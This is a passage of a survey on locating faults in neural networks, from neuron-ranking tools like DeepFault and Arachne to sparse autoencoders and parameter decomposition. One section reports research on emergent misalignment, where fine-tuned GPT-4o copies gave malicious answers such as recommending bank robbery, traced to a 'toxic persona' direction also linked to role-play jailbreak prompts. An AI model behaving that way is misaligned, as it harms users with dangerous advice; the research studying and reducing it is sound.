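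The comparison has a further problem when k is large. When ten neurons were selected at random instead of one, the altered images fooled the MNIST networks less often, and accuracy rose to between 0.75 and 0.87. Exciting ten unrelated neurons often requires opposite changes to the same pixel, and the average of those changes is then close to zero. The top-ranked neurons seem to conflict less. Eniser and colleagues noticed that images altered to excite the first few also tended to excite the next few on the list. So part of the gap at large k may come from agreement among the selected neurons, and the single-neuron results are more reliable.

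### Ranking paths through the network

A flaw may occupy a chain of neurons rather than the individual neurons that DeepFault identifies, since a neuron acts only through the neurons after it. Hashemifar and colleagues built a method around this idea. It divides the output score for an image among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. In each layer, it keeps the smallest group of neurons that accounts for more than 70% of the score. It then applies Tarantula, Ochiai or a third formula to those neurons only, and links the most suspicious ones in successive layers into a path. To test a path, it excites the neurons one layer at a time while keeping the earlier ones active.

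On the CIFAR-10 networks, the path method reduced accuracy much more than DeepFault did. On the third network, with Ochiai and 50 neurons, the path method left 15% of the altered images correctly classified, while DeepFault left almost all of them. But this is the same test as before, and a neuron can influence the output without being defective. The comparison also lacks a random baseline. The path method changed the images more, which may account for some of the extra errors. On MNIST with ten neurons, its total change per image was about twice DeepFault's.

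The study also reran DeepFault on networks of the same shapes and found a weaker effect. On the first MNIST network, exciting one neuron chosen with Tarantula left 38% of images correctly classified, compared with 26% in the original experiment. With Ochiai, the figure was 54%, compared with 16% originally, and 54% is close to the original result for random neurons. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because the networks were trained separately and the later study used all 9,631 correctly classified test images, while the earlier one used 100. Still, a smaller effect in a larger sample is discouraging.

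Hashemifar and colleagues also compared which neurons the formulas selected. Ochiai and the third formula mostly agreed, while Tarantula picked a distinct set, especially in the convolutional networks (designed for images and used here for CIFAR-10). DeepFault and the path method also overlapped much less in those networks. They take these differences as a sign that the methods complement each other. The differences could equally mean that there is no particular set of neurons to find, since methods searching for the same set would probably agree more.

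They also concede that while a wrong output from a program indicates a bug, a network's misclassification does not necessarily indicate one, because nobody expects a network to classify everything correctly.

### Choosing weights and searching for new values

Methods that work on weights can use gradients instead of looking at which neurons are active. During training, a number called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Lines of code have no gradient because they can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

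Sohn and colleagues' tool, Arachne, gives each weight two scores on the misclassified inputs. These are the loss gradient and the weight's effect on the output, which is the weight multiplied by the activation that passes through it. Arachne first keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for every input it has to repair. From these, it selects every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. It considers only weights that lead into the output layer, on the grounds that changes further back would disturb more of the network's correct behavior.

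In the camel network, four weights lead into the output. The network gives the beach cow a 95% probability of being a camel, using the standard conversion from logits to probabilities. The scores are as follows.

| Weight | Value | Size of loss gradient | Size of effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to camel | 2 | 1.91 | 4 |
| A to cow | −1 | 1.91 | 2 |
| B to cow | 2 | 0.95 | 2 |
| B to camel | −1 | 0.95 | 1 |

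Arachne would select the weight from A to the camel logit because no other weight beats it on either score. Setting it to 0 corrects the beach cow's label, with logits of −1 for camel and 0 for cow, and the other two photos keep their correct labels. But this repair differs from the three in the first section. Arachne doesn't consider the weight from sand to A, which most people would call the mistake, because it leads into a hidden layer.

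After selecting weights, Arachne searches for new values with particle swarm optimization, which tries 100 sets of values at once and repeatedly moves each set toward the best ones found so far. A set does well if it corrects the wrong answers and preserves a sample of 200 right ones.

Sohn and colleagues tested the selection step on three image classifiers, for clothing, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They stopped training early so that the networks would make plenty of mistakes. In each of 30 attempts, the tool had to correct one misclassified image without breaking any of the 200 others. The full method succeeded in 63% of the attempts on traffic signs, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on clothing. Selection by gradient alone succeeded in 27% on traffic signs and 20% on CIFAR-10. Random selection never succeeded on any of the three.

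They conclude that localization is a necessary step for repair, but the comparison was uneven. The two simpler methods, gradient and random selection, chose as many weights as there were images to repair, which in this experiment was one. In the CIFAR-10 network, 4,096 neurons feed ten outputs, so random selection had to pick one useful weight out of 40,960, while the full method could pick several. (In a later experiment with five images at a time, it picked between four and six on average.) A fairer baseline would have drawn the same number of weights at random. The comparison between gradient and random selection is fair in this respect, as both changed one weight. But a large gradient means, by definition, that changing the weight a little will change the loss a lot. It isn't surprising that such a weight is more useful for repair than a random one, and it need not be the weight that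 caused the error.

The experiment with five images gives better evidence for the view. Sohn and colleagues took the most common CIFAR-10 error, in which the network mistakes a cat for a dog, and ran Arachne 30 times on different samples of five such images. If the flaw sits in particular weights, the runs should keep selecting the same ones, and to some extent they did. The runs selected 86 different weights in total, compared with about 163 if none had overlapped. For samples of five mixed errors, they selected 145 different weights out of a possible 168.

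So the same kind of error does lead back to some of the same weights. But some overlap would appear even if every weight were as good as training could make it. When a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the loss gradients are largest for weights that lead into the "cat" and "dog" outputs, because those two outputs are the most wrong. Weights into the other eight outputs are rarely on the list. Also, 86 weights is a large number of locations for one error.

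The repairs look more like a shift in which class the network favors than the removal of a defect. Arachne reduced the number of test images of cats misclassified as dogs by about 21%. Across all classes, it corrected 106 test images on average and caused 98 others to be newly misclassified. About 90 of the corrected images were cats, and about 51 of the newly misclassified ones were dogs. The network had become more likely to output "cat", so it classified more cats correctly but also got more dogs wrong. Sohn and colleagues likewise describe the patch as a shift in the model's priorities rather than as learning. They also doubt that a misbehaving network can be said to contain a fault, and use the word only for convenience.

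### Comparing the network with its earlier self

A single weight has no intended value to compare it with, so NeuRecover, a later tool, compares it with its values from earlier in training. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) reason in *NEURECOVER* that if the network used to classify an image correctly and now gets it wrong, the earlier weights show what has changed for the worse. Delta debugging can compare two versions of a program in much the same way.

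NeuRecover compares the network after its last pass through the training data with the network one pass earlier. It identifies the images that became misclassified and those that became correctly classified. It then selects weights that changed a lot between the two versions and strongly affect the newly misclassified images, leaving out any that strongly affect the newly correct ones. Unlike Arachne, it also considers weights in dense hidden layers. It searches for new values as Arachne does but scores candidates differently.

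Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover on nine combinations of three network designs and three image collections. They compared it with their own version of Arachne because Arachne's code was not public. NeuRecover broke far fewer correct answers than Arachne in most cases. On the weakest CIFAR-10 network, for example, Arachne corrected 18% of the errors but broke 38% of the correct answers, and accuracy fell from 58% to 43%. NeuRecover corrected 9% of the errors and broke 9% of the correct answers, and accuracy fell to 56%.

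That result is better, but it is still a decrease. For the networks trained for ten passes through the data, the longer of the two training lengths tested, NeuRecover lowered overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations, while retraining from the start with the misclassified images added raised it in all nine. Retraining had an advantage because ten passes had not fully trained the networks. NeuRecover was designed to avoid breaking correct answers, and it broke fewer than retraining did in six of the nine combinations.

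Tokui and colleagues say that the history helped to find the right weights, but their results are mixed. When they dropped the requirement that a weight had changed a lot, accuracy after the repair was higher in four of the nine combinations, including all three on CIFAR-10. The new scoring rule mattered much more. When they kept the same selected weights but used Arachne's old scoring rule, the loss of accuracy on one of the clothing networks grew from less than 0.1 percentage points to almost 12. Most of NeuRecover's advantage over Arachne therefore seems to come from a more careful search, and less from a better choice of weights.

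*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes how some of the same engineers at Fujitsu tried the approach on a practical task, using a network that sorts photographs of cars into seven classes. The network was trained and tested on 10,186 images. The engineers had to leave out the training history because nobody had recorded it. Their simplified tool, NeuRecoverLite, selects weights that strongly affect failing images but not passing ones. This is close to the original idea behind a spectrum, except that it considers which weights affect an image's result instead of which lines of code a test executes.

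Nakagawa and colleagues tried to correct a network's errors on one kind of photograph without causing new errors on photographs of that kind. They tested 66 combinations of settings, running each ten times. No combination achieved this for cars partly hidden behind something. Some did for photos of the front or back of a car, but the gain in accuracy was small. When they required that there be no new errors in either the training or the test images, the tool typically corrected one image or none, and with some settings it barely changed the weights.

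If separate weights caused the failures, the engineers should have been able to change those weights without affecting the correct answers. They could hardly do so, even though the selection rule was designed to favor weights that mattered only for the failures. This suggests that the same weights produced both the failures and the correct answers. One network and one search procedure can't settle the matter, since a better search might find changes that this one missed.

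Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ArchRepair*, tested how much adjusting a single neuron improves image classifiers. In each of three networks of different sizes, they found the neuron with the largest gradient on 100 misclassified images and retrained only that neuron's weights. On CIFAR-10, this raised the largest network's accuracy from 85.31% to 85.39%, while retraining all its weights raised it to 87.43%. Most other cases were similar, although retraining all the weights slightly lowered one network's accuracy. On a harder image collection, adjusting one neuron in the largest network did not change its accuracy.

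Overall accuracy mixes many kinds of error, so a specific flaw could still sit in a specific neuron despite these numbers. But they are evidence against DeepFault's broader claim that a few badly trained neurons cause a network's poor performance. If that were true, fixing the worst one should have raised accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Single weights that a model cannot do without

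The experiments so far used small image classifiers. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu and colleagues identified individual weights whose removal ruins a language model, even though these models have billions of weights. They found these super weights by looking for unusual spikes in the activations.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, a follow-up from July 2026, confirms that super weights are critical in the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo, an open language model. But a large value is not enough to make a weight critical, since setting the largest weights to zero in two models had no effect on any of three measures. The original evaluation covered only a few model families, mainly LLaMA and OLMo, and searching by size alone does not find critical weights in every modern model.

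Super weights show that a single weight in a large model can matter, but they don't show that flaws sit in single weights. A model works normally with its super weights in place and fails when one is removed. Similarly, line 1 of the middle-of-three program from the previous section reads the three numbers, and deleting it would break the program on nearly every input, but line 1 is correct and the fault is in line 7. If removing a part makes the output collapse, the system depends on that part. Finding a flaw requires a change that corrects something the system was getting wrong.

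A weight can be important without being a good place to intervene. The 2026 paper also reports on training the super weights of the two OLMo models directly, as well as the weights around them, and its title calls selective training a failure.

A super weight would be the location of a fault in the full sense in one situation, where a hardware error has set it to zero in one copy of a model. That copy would fail, and comparing it with the original file would show which weight was wrong and what its value should be. This is as close as a network comes to a faulty line of code with a known fix. The same comparison is not possible for a flaw that arose in training, because there is no file containing the correct weights.

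### Tokens that the model barely saw

The view is more plausible for a language model's embedding table, which holds a separate row of weights, called an embedding, for each token. The model begins by looking up each token of its input in this table. People usually fix the list of tokens before they train the model, often using a different collection of text. Some tokens therefore rarely occur in the training text, so their rows get little training. Prompts that contain such a token can produce strange output. Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to the problem in 2023 with "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that had become a token and that some GPT models could not repeat when asked to. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents a way to detect undertrained tokens automatically.

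In the embedding table, unlike the rest of the network, the model uses a row only if the row's token appears in the input. A row therefore either runs or does not run, like a line of code, and nobody has to choose a threshold for deciding whether it ran. Suppose that five of 20 prompts contain an undertrained token, and that the model fails on exactly those five. The token's row has run in every failing test and in no passing test, so Tarantula and Ochiai both give it a score of 1. Most other weights have run in all 20 tests and get a Tarantula score of 0.5.

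There is also independent evidence that the row is badly trained. DeepFault inferred poor training from the damage a neuron could do. For a token, one can instead count how often it occurred in the training text, if that text is available, or examine the row itself. Either check is possible before anyone has seen the model fail, and would give a different result for an equally influential row that was properly trained.

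Undertrained tokens therefore come closer than anything else here to a flaw with a specific location in the weights. They are such a clear case because each row serves a single token, so the model can have a bad row without its affecting anything else. This is unusual, since the neurons and weights in later layers take part in almost everything the model does. A row also explains only failures on inputs that contain its token. No single row corresponds to a flaw like the camel network's reliance on sand, which shows up across many different photographs.

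## The view that a flaw lies in directions spread over many neurons

The camel network's response to sand is spread over both of its neurons, one of which also responds to humps and the other to horns. Some researchers think this is usual in large networks. If they are right, ranking individual neurons or weights will rarely isolate a flaw, and fault localization methods should rank directions instead.

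### Many neurons for each item, many items for each neuron

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes networks that represent each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. In a local representation, by contrast, each thing has its own unit. Memories in a distributed network are also spread out. Storing a new one slightly changes a very large number of weights, and each weight helps to store many memories, so it is "impossible to point to a particular place" where any one memory is stored.

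Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. The patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, so the same weight changes also make the network more likely to answer that gorillas like onions. Hinton and colleagues consider this an advantage, because similar animals often have similar tastes. But a false lesson would spread in the same way, so training on a narrow mistake could produce a broad flaw.

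In "Distributed Representations" (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart describe networks with separate modules for different kinds of thing. Representations are spread within each module rather than over the whole network, an arrangement they call "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A flaw might therefore be traceable to one module even if no single neuron in it is to blame.

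### Why sparse features can share neurons

A distributed representation doesn't have to hold more features than it has neurons. Two neurons could represent two features along perpendicular diagonals, and anyone who knew the diagonals could separate the features perfectly. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies when this happens, using a very small network that compresses a list of feature values, x, into a smaller number of neurons and then tries to recover the list.

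h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here h holds the activations of the hidden neurons. W is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction. Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared differences between x and x′, with errors on important features counting for more.

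Suppose there are three features, A, B and C (letters that stood for neurons in the camel network), but only two hidden neurons. The three features' directions can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle.

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads a feature back by projecting h onto the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. If only C is present, with a value of 1, then h is (−0.5, −0.87), and its projections onto A, B and C are −0.5, −0.5 and 1. ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, so with b at zero the network recovers the input exactly. If B and C are both present, h is (−1, 0), and the network recovers each of them at only half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out, so h is (0, 0) and the network recovers none of them.

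Sharing therefore does no harm when features occur one at a time, but a lot when they occur together. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs. If each of the three features independently appears in 10% of inputs, only about 3% of inputs contain two or more of them. If each appears in half of the inputs, the figure is 50%.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden neurons on five features of varying importance. When every feature was usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without ReLU never represented more features than it had neurons, because it had no way to discard the interference between features. Larger networks have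 room for many more features, since the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Elhage and colleagues used artificial data and say that it's "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but they also give an argument for directions that doesn't depend on superposition. A reversible linear transformation could be applied to a transformer's residual stream and undone in the weights that read from it. The model would give the same outputs, but each entry in the stream would stand for something different. A ranking of single entries would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This argument is weaker for layers that apply ReLU or a similar function to each neuron separately, because this gives individual neurons a special role, and some of them respond to one recognizable thing.

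### A flaw that no neuron matches

Suppose the two hidden neurons belong to a larger network that goes wrong whenever C is present. The neurons are linear, so they keep negative totals instead of replacing them with zero. A tester has twelve inputs, four for each of the three features, and each input contains only one feature. The four with C fail.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Projection onto C | Result |
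|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with A | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | pass |
| Four with B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | pass |
| Four with C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | fail |

Ochiai's score depends on what the tester treats as active.

| Part and rule for "active" | Failing inputs (of 4) | Passing inputs (of 8) | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron above 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Second neuron above 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| First neuron beyond 0.6 in either direction | 0 | 4 | 0 |
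| Second neuron beyond 0.6 in either direction | 4 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Projection onto C above 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of zero, as in DeepFault's yes-or-no record, neither neuron looks suspicious. If large negative activations count too, the second neuron scores 4 / √(4 × 8) = 4 / √32 = 0.71. But that neuron also carries B. Switching it off would turn the activations for both B and C into (−0.5, 0), so the rest of the network could no longer distinguish them. The direction C scores 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1, since it is active on every failing input and on no passing one.

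Another direction, (0, −1), scores as well as C. It is the second neuron with its sign reversed, and its projections for the three kinds of input are 0, −0.87 and 0.87, which give it a perfect score of 1. The twelve tests can't show which of the two directions the network uses.

Removing C also has side effects. If the tester subtracts the C part from every activation, A changes from (1, 0) to (0.75, −0.43), and its reading drops from 1 to 0.75. To leave A and B unchanged, the tester has to remove the direction only on inputs where C is active.

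### Searching activations for directions

The example supplied the directions, but in a real network researchers have to find them among infinitely many candidates. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on recorded activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a long list of numbers z, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder assigns a direction d to each latent and rebuilds the activation as a sum of these directions, weighted by the latents.

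a′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training makes a′ close to a while keeping few latents active. One way is to minimize

‖a − a′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

where λ sets how strongly training favors zeros. Another is to keep only the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. In the example with two neurons, three latents with the directions A, B and C could rebuild every activation using just one latent at a time. The full set of directions is the autoencoder's dictionary.

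Sparse latents restore the yes-or-no record of activity that spectrum-based localization has for programs but not for dense networks. A latent is exactly zero on most inputs, so it can be counted as active whenever it is nonzero, without a threshold for each neuron. Whoever trains the autoencoder still has to choose λ or k, which controls how sparse the latents are.

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together in the recorded activations, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. If every camel in the photographs stands on sand, an autoencoder can rebuild the activations as well with a single latent for "camel on sand" as with two separate latents. The coincidence in the data that caused the camel network's flaw can therefore also keep the autoencoder from revealing it, unless the photographs include cows on beaches.

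### Splitting the weights themselves

A direction in the activations shows where information is, but not which weights put it there or act on it. Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed a first version, which was slow and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute and is more reliable.

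The method writes each weight table as a sum of simple pieces called rank-one matrices. Each piece detects one direction in its input and adds one direction to its output, in proportion to the strength of the first. For every input, a small helper network estimates each piece's causal importance, a number from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and checks that the network's output stays the same. It also penalizes high importance, so a piece keeps a high value only if removing it would change the output. The random numbers test many combinations of removals. Without them, two pieces with opposite effects could both be rated unimportant, because removing them together would change nothing.

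Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose structure they already knew, including the one with five features and two neurons. For that network, they allowed the method 20 pieces. Five matched the five feature directions almost perfectly, and the other 15 were close to zero.

For the network with A, B and C, the corresponding result would be three pieces, each with one nonzero column. Deleting C's piece would leave the activations for A and B unchanged, because those inputs never use it. Subtracting the direction C from the activations did disturb them. So if a flaw belongs to one feature, removing it from the weights can disturb other features less than removing it from the activations.

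In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied an improved version of the method to a real, though very small, language model with 67 million weights (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). They split its 24 main weight tables into 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 of these did anything, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. As well as removing pieces at random, this version searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

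Attention heads are the parallel units with which a transformer moves information between tokens. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one head mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers would usually call it a previous-token head. But the pieces of the weights behind this behavior extend across several heads in the layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the interaction between two of these pieces, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended strongly to them. Someone trying to locate the behavior in a single head would have picked the most obvious one and missed the others.

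### Bad advice and the toxic persona

The best-known attempt to trace a real flaw to directions concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. (Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples.) The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, investigated why. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave every copy the same 44 test prompts. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways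 to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting first.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on middle-layer activations from the GPT-4o base model. It had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active for any token. They ran the test prompts through the original model and nine of the misaligned ones, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. This step resembles spectrum-based localization because it ranks parts by their association with the bad behavior.

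The researchers then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents, adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations, and checked whether its answers became misaligned. They kept the ten latents that had the strongest effect while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Steering the misaligned models away from these ten directions reduced their misalignment.

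The strongest was latent 10, numbered for its place in the first ranking. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs on prompts meant to get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Most of the next strongest latents relate to sarcasm or satire, including sarcastic bad advice. None of the nine latents whose activation had risen more than latent 10's made the final ten, so the ranking by association would not have been enough.

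In the comparison across fine-tuning fields, the rise in latent 10's activation separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. The activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning answers were bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Scores on that test began to rise only once 25% of the health-advice answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

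Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including villains. Making a villain more active is an easy way to make bad car advice more likely, but it also makes the villain's other behavior more likely.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the same pattern in four models with publicly available weights. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and rule-breaking personas. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way brought their rates of misalignment nearly back to the original levels. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to GPT-4o or to one autoencoder.

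### Whether another dictionary would have the same entry

Unlike lines of code, the latents in a sparse autoencoder can change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. The problem appeared in three language models and was worse for autoencoders that keep only the largest latents, the kind Wang and colleagues used. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary of latents is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. The problem evidently persists, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not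 Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

A second autoencoder trained on GPT-4o might have no latent that matches latent 10. It could have two that split its job, or one that mixes it with sarcasm. But Soligo and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues describe, found a direction of this general kind without an autoencoder. They subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the result to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them behave better. The possible differences between autoencoders are a good reason not to treat latent 10 as a fixed part of GPT-4o, like line 7 of a program, but they are a much weaker reason to doubt that some similar direction controls the behavior.

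Parameter decomposition is supposed to be less arbitrary, because its pieces must add up to the model's weights. In the 67-million-weight model, the number of active pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 whether the method could use half as many pieces as in the main experiment or four times as many. Comparable tools that decompose activations kept adding features as their dictionaries grew. Even so, two versions of parameter decomposition have divided the same toy model differently. The method of Braun and colleagues split a table of output weights into about 100 components, one for each input feature, while the stochastic method treated the whole table as a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the 100-component result was wrong and attribute it to a badly chosen setting. They may well be right, but the parts can depend heavily on the settings, even in a tiny network.

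### The part that stays unexplained

No dictionary rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the missing part can matter more than one would expect from the reconstruction error. One way to measure the loss is to substitute the rebuilt activations for the originals and estimate how much training compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues report that when one layer's activations in GPT-4 were replaced with those rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as it would have with 10% of its training compute.

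Their own decomposition of the 67-million-weight model recovered between 8% and 27% with the pieces rated unimportant removed, depending on the method of removal. This compares well, since it covers the whole model instead of one layer. With every piece switched on, the figure was 82%. So the pieces together do nearly everything the model does, but the claim that only about 205 of them matter for each token is more approximate. A longer search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that wrecked the output.

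The dictionary's incompleteness matters less when the search succeeds. Steering adds a direction to the model's own activations and leaves the unexplained part in place, so the evidence about latent 10 doesn't require a perfect dictionary. But when a search finds nothing, the flaw may lie in the part that the dictionary fails to capture, so the result is poor evidence that the model is sound.

### Controlling a behavior and causing it

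Making a model misbehave by steering it along a direction doesn't prove that the direction causes its ordinary misbehavior. DeepFault's experiments on neurons had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues have better evidence, because steering the opposite way reduced existing misbehavior. But that steering might work by making the model more polite in general, without undoing what the fine-tuning changed.

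Their own results show that latent 10 can't explain all the bad behavior. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which other latents did produce. Each fine-tuned model had its own mix of bad behaviors, and none of the mixes matched the effect of any one latent. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, some of the resulting models gave incoherent and sometimes misaligned answers while latent 10 was barely active. They call their understanding of how the latents relate to behavior "limited".

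Finding the direction before the flaw exists would be a stronger test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes persona directions from a model that has not yet been made misaligned and compares their effect with that of an equal number of random directions. The persona directions therefore can't have been chosen to fit the damage, and the random ones control for the possibility that any sufficiently large push would have the same effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, still open, that harmful fine-tuning degrades the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while holding its characters' questionnaire answers steady. If the assistant still becomes more villainous, the collapse isn't needed to explain the change.

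Even if the persona direction causes the bad answers, it may not be the flaw. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder learned latent 10 from the base model, before any fine-tuning on bad advice. There the direction presumably helped to predict what unpleasant characters say, which a language model should be able to do. The toxic persona direction seems to be like the harmless "no discount" line in the ticket program, which runs at the wrong time because of the faulty comparison. The error is that the fine-tuned weights activate the direction when someone asks for advice.

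Those weight changes can be very compact. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues studied emergent misalignment with fine-tuning as small as one rank-one addition to a single weight table. Two directions describe such an addition exactly, one that it detects and one that it writes, yet it can alter every number in the table. A list of the most suspicious individual weights would therefore describe the flaw badly, even though its location is very precise. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more than this, so most flaws will not have such a compact description.

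Wang and colleagues also removed the misbehavior without using any direction. They took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which left 0.1% of its answers misaligned. Using the same number of examples of correct health advice instead lowered the share to 0.5%.

### Networks trained to use fewer connections

Spread over many neurons depends partly on how people train the network, so the case for directions varies between networks. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), changing the strength of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks or grows weights during training, changed the degree of superposition.

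Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights had to be zero. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model did not duplicate the circuit's function.

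A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models each have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. DeepFault and Arachne needed this kind of interpretability but didn't have it. The paper also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so changing a weight to correct one behavior could still disturb another.

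These circuits perform simple tasks correctly, and it is only a reasonable guess that a sparse model's mistakes would be equally compact. A sparse copy of a dense model might also lack the dense model's flaw, so engineers can't rely on training a copy and looking for the flaw there. Gao and colleagues began to address this problem by training sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. With a good enough bridge, someone could locate a behavior in a few weights of the sparse model and then find the corresponding direction in the dense one.

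## The view that the fault lies in the training data, reward or settings

A network's weights are the output of a training program, so some researchers look for the fault in what goes into that program. For them, the counterpart of a faulty line is a wrong label on a training example, a badly chosen reward or loss function, or a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022) say in *DeepFD* that looking for suspicious neurons "might be a detour". Adjusting the neurons' weights may improve the network, but it doesn't fix the mistake in the training program.

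The work on bad advice described in the previous section supports this view. Wang and colleagues' aligned and misaligned copies of GPT-4o differed only in the answers used for fine-tuning, so the data caused the misalignment, whichever weights it changed.

### Source code and compiled code

Programmers debug source code rather than the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it. They could patch the instructions, but the next compilation would bring the fault back. Similarly, if engineers correct the camel network by setting the weight from sand to neuron A to 0, and later retrain it on the same photographs, it will probably learn to rely on sand again.

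The comparison fails in other ways. A compiler can record which source line produced which instruction, and a debugger uses this record to trace a crash to a source line. Training has no such record, because every example and every setting affects a great many weights. No line of the training program corresponds to the weight from sand to A. Training also normally starts from random weights, so running the same program twice gives two different networks, possibly with different accuracy.

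Failures are also harder to recognize, because a single misclassification doesn't show that the training program has a fault. Most of the tools below therefore look for networks that do badly overall. Coverage doesn't help locate the fault either, because most lines of a training program are executed in every run.

### Three ways to examine a training program

Cao and colleagues describe a short program from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow that trains a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network's accuracy stays at around 50%, no better than guessing. They identify three faults: an unsuitable learning rate, an unsuitable loss function, and too few epochs (passes through the training data).

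One approach is to watch the numbers inside the network during training. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, check each layer's outputs, the loss, the accuracy, the weights and the latest weight changes after every batch of examples. Their tool stops training if it finds one of these symptoms:

- a value has become infinite or undefined
- a layer's average value has been exactly zero too often
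- an average has not changed for 50 steps
- the loss has stopped falling and the accuracy has stopped rising.

Where it can, it then names the layer and the stage of training at which the symptom appeared.

DeepLocalize detected a problem in 34 of 40 faulty programs and located the fault in 21. The checks built into Keras, the library the programs used, together detected problems in 32 but located no faults, because they only report when training went wrong. All 40 programs were faulty, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

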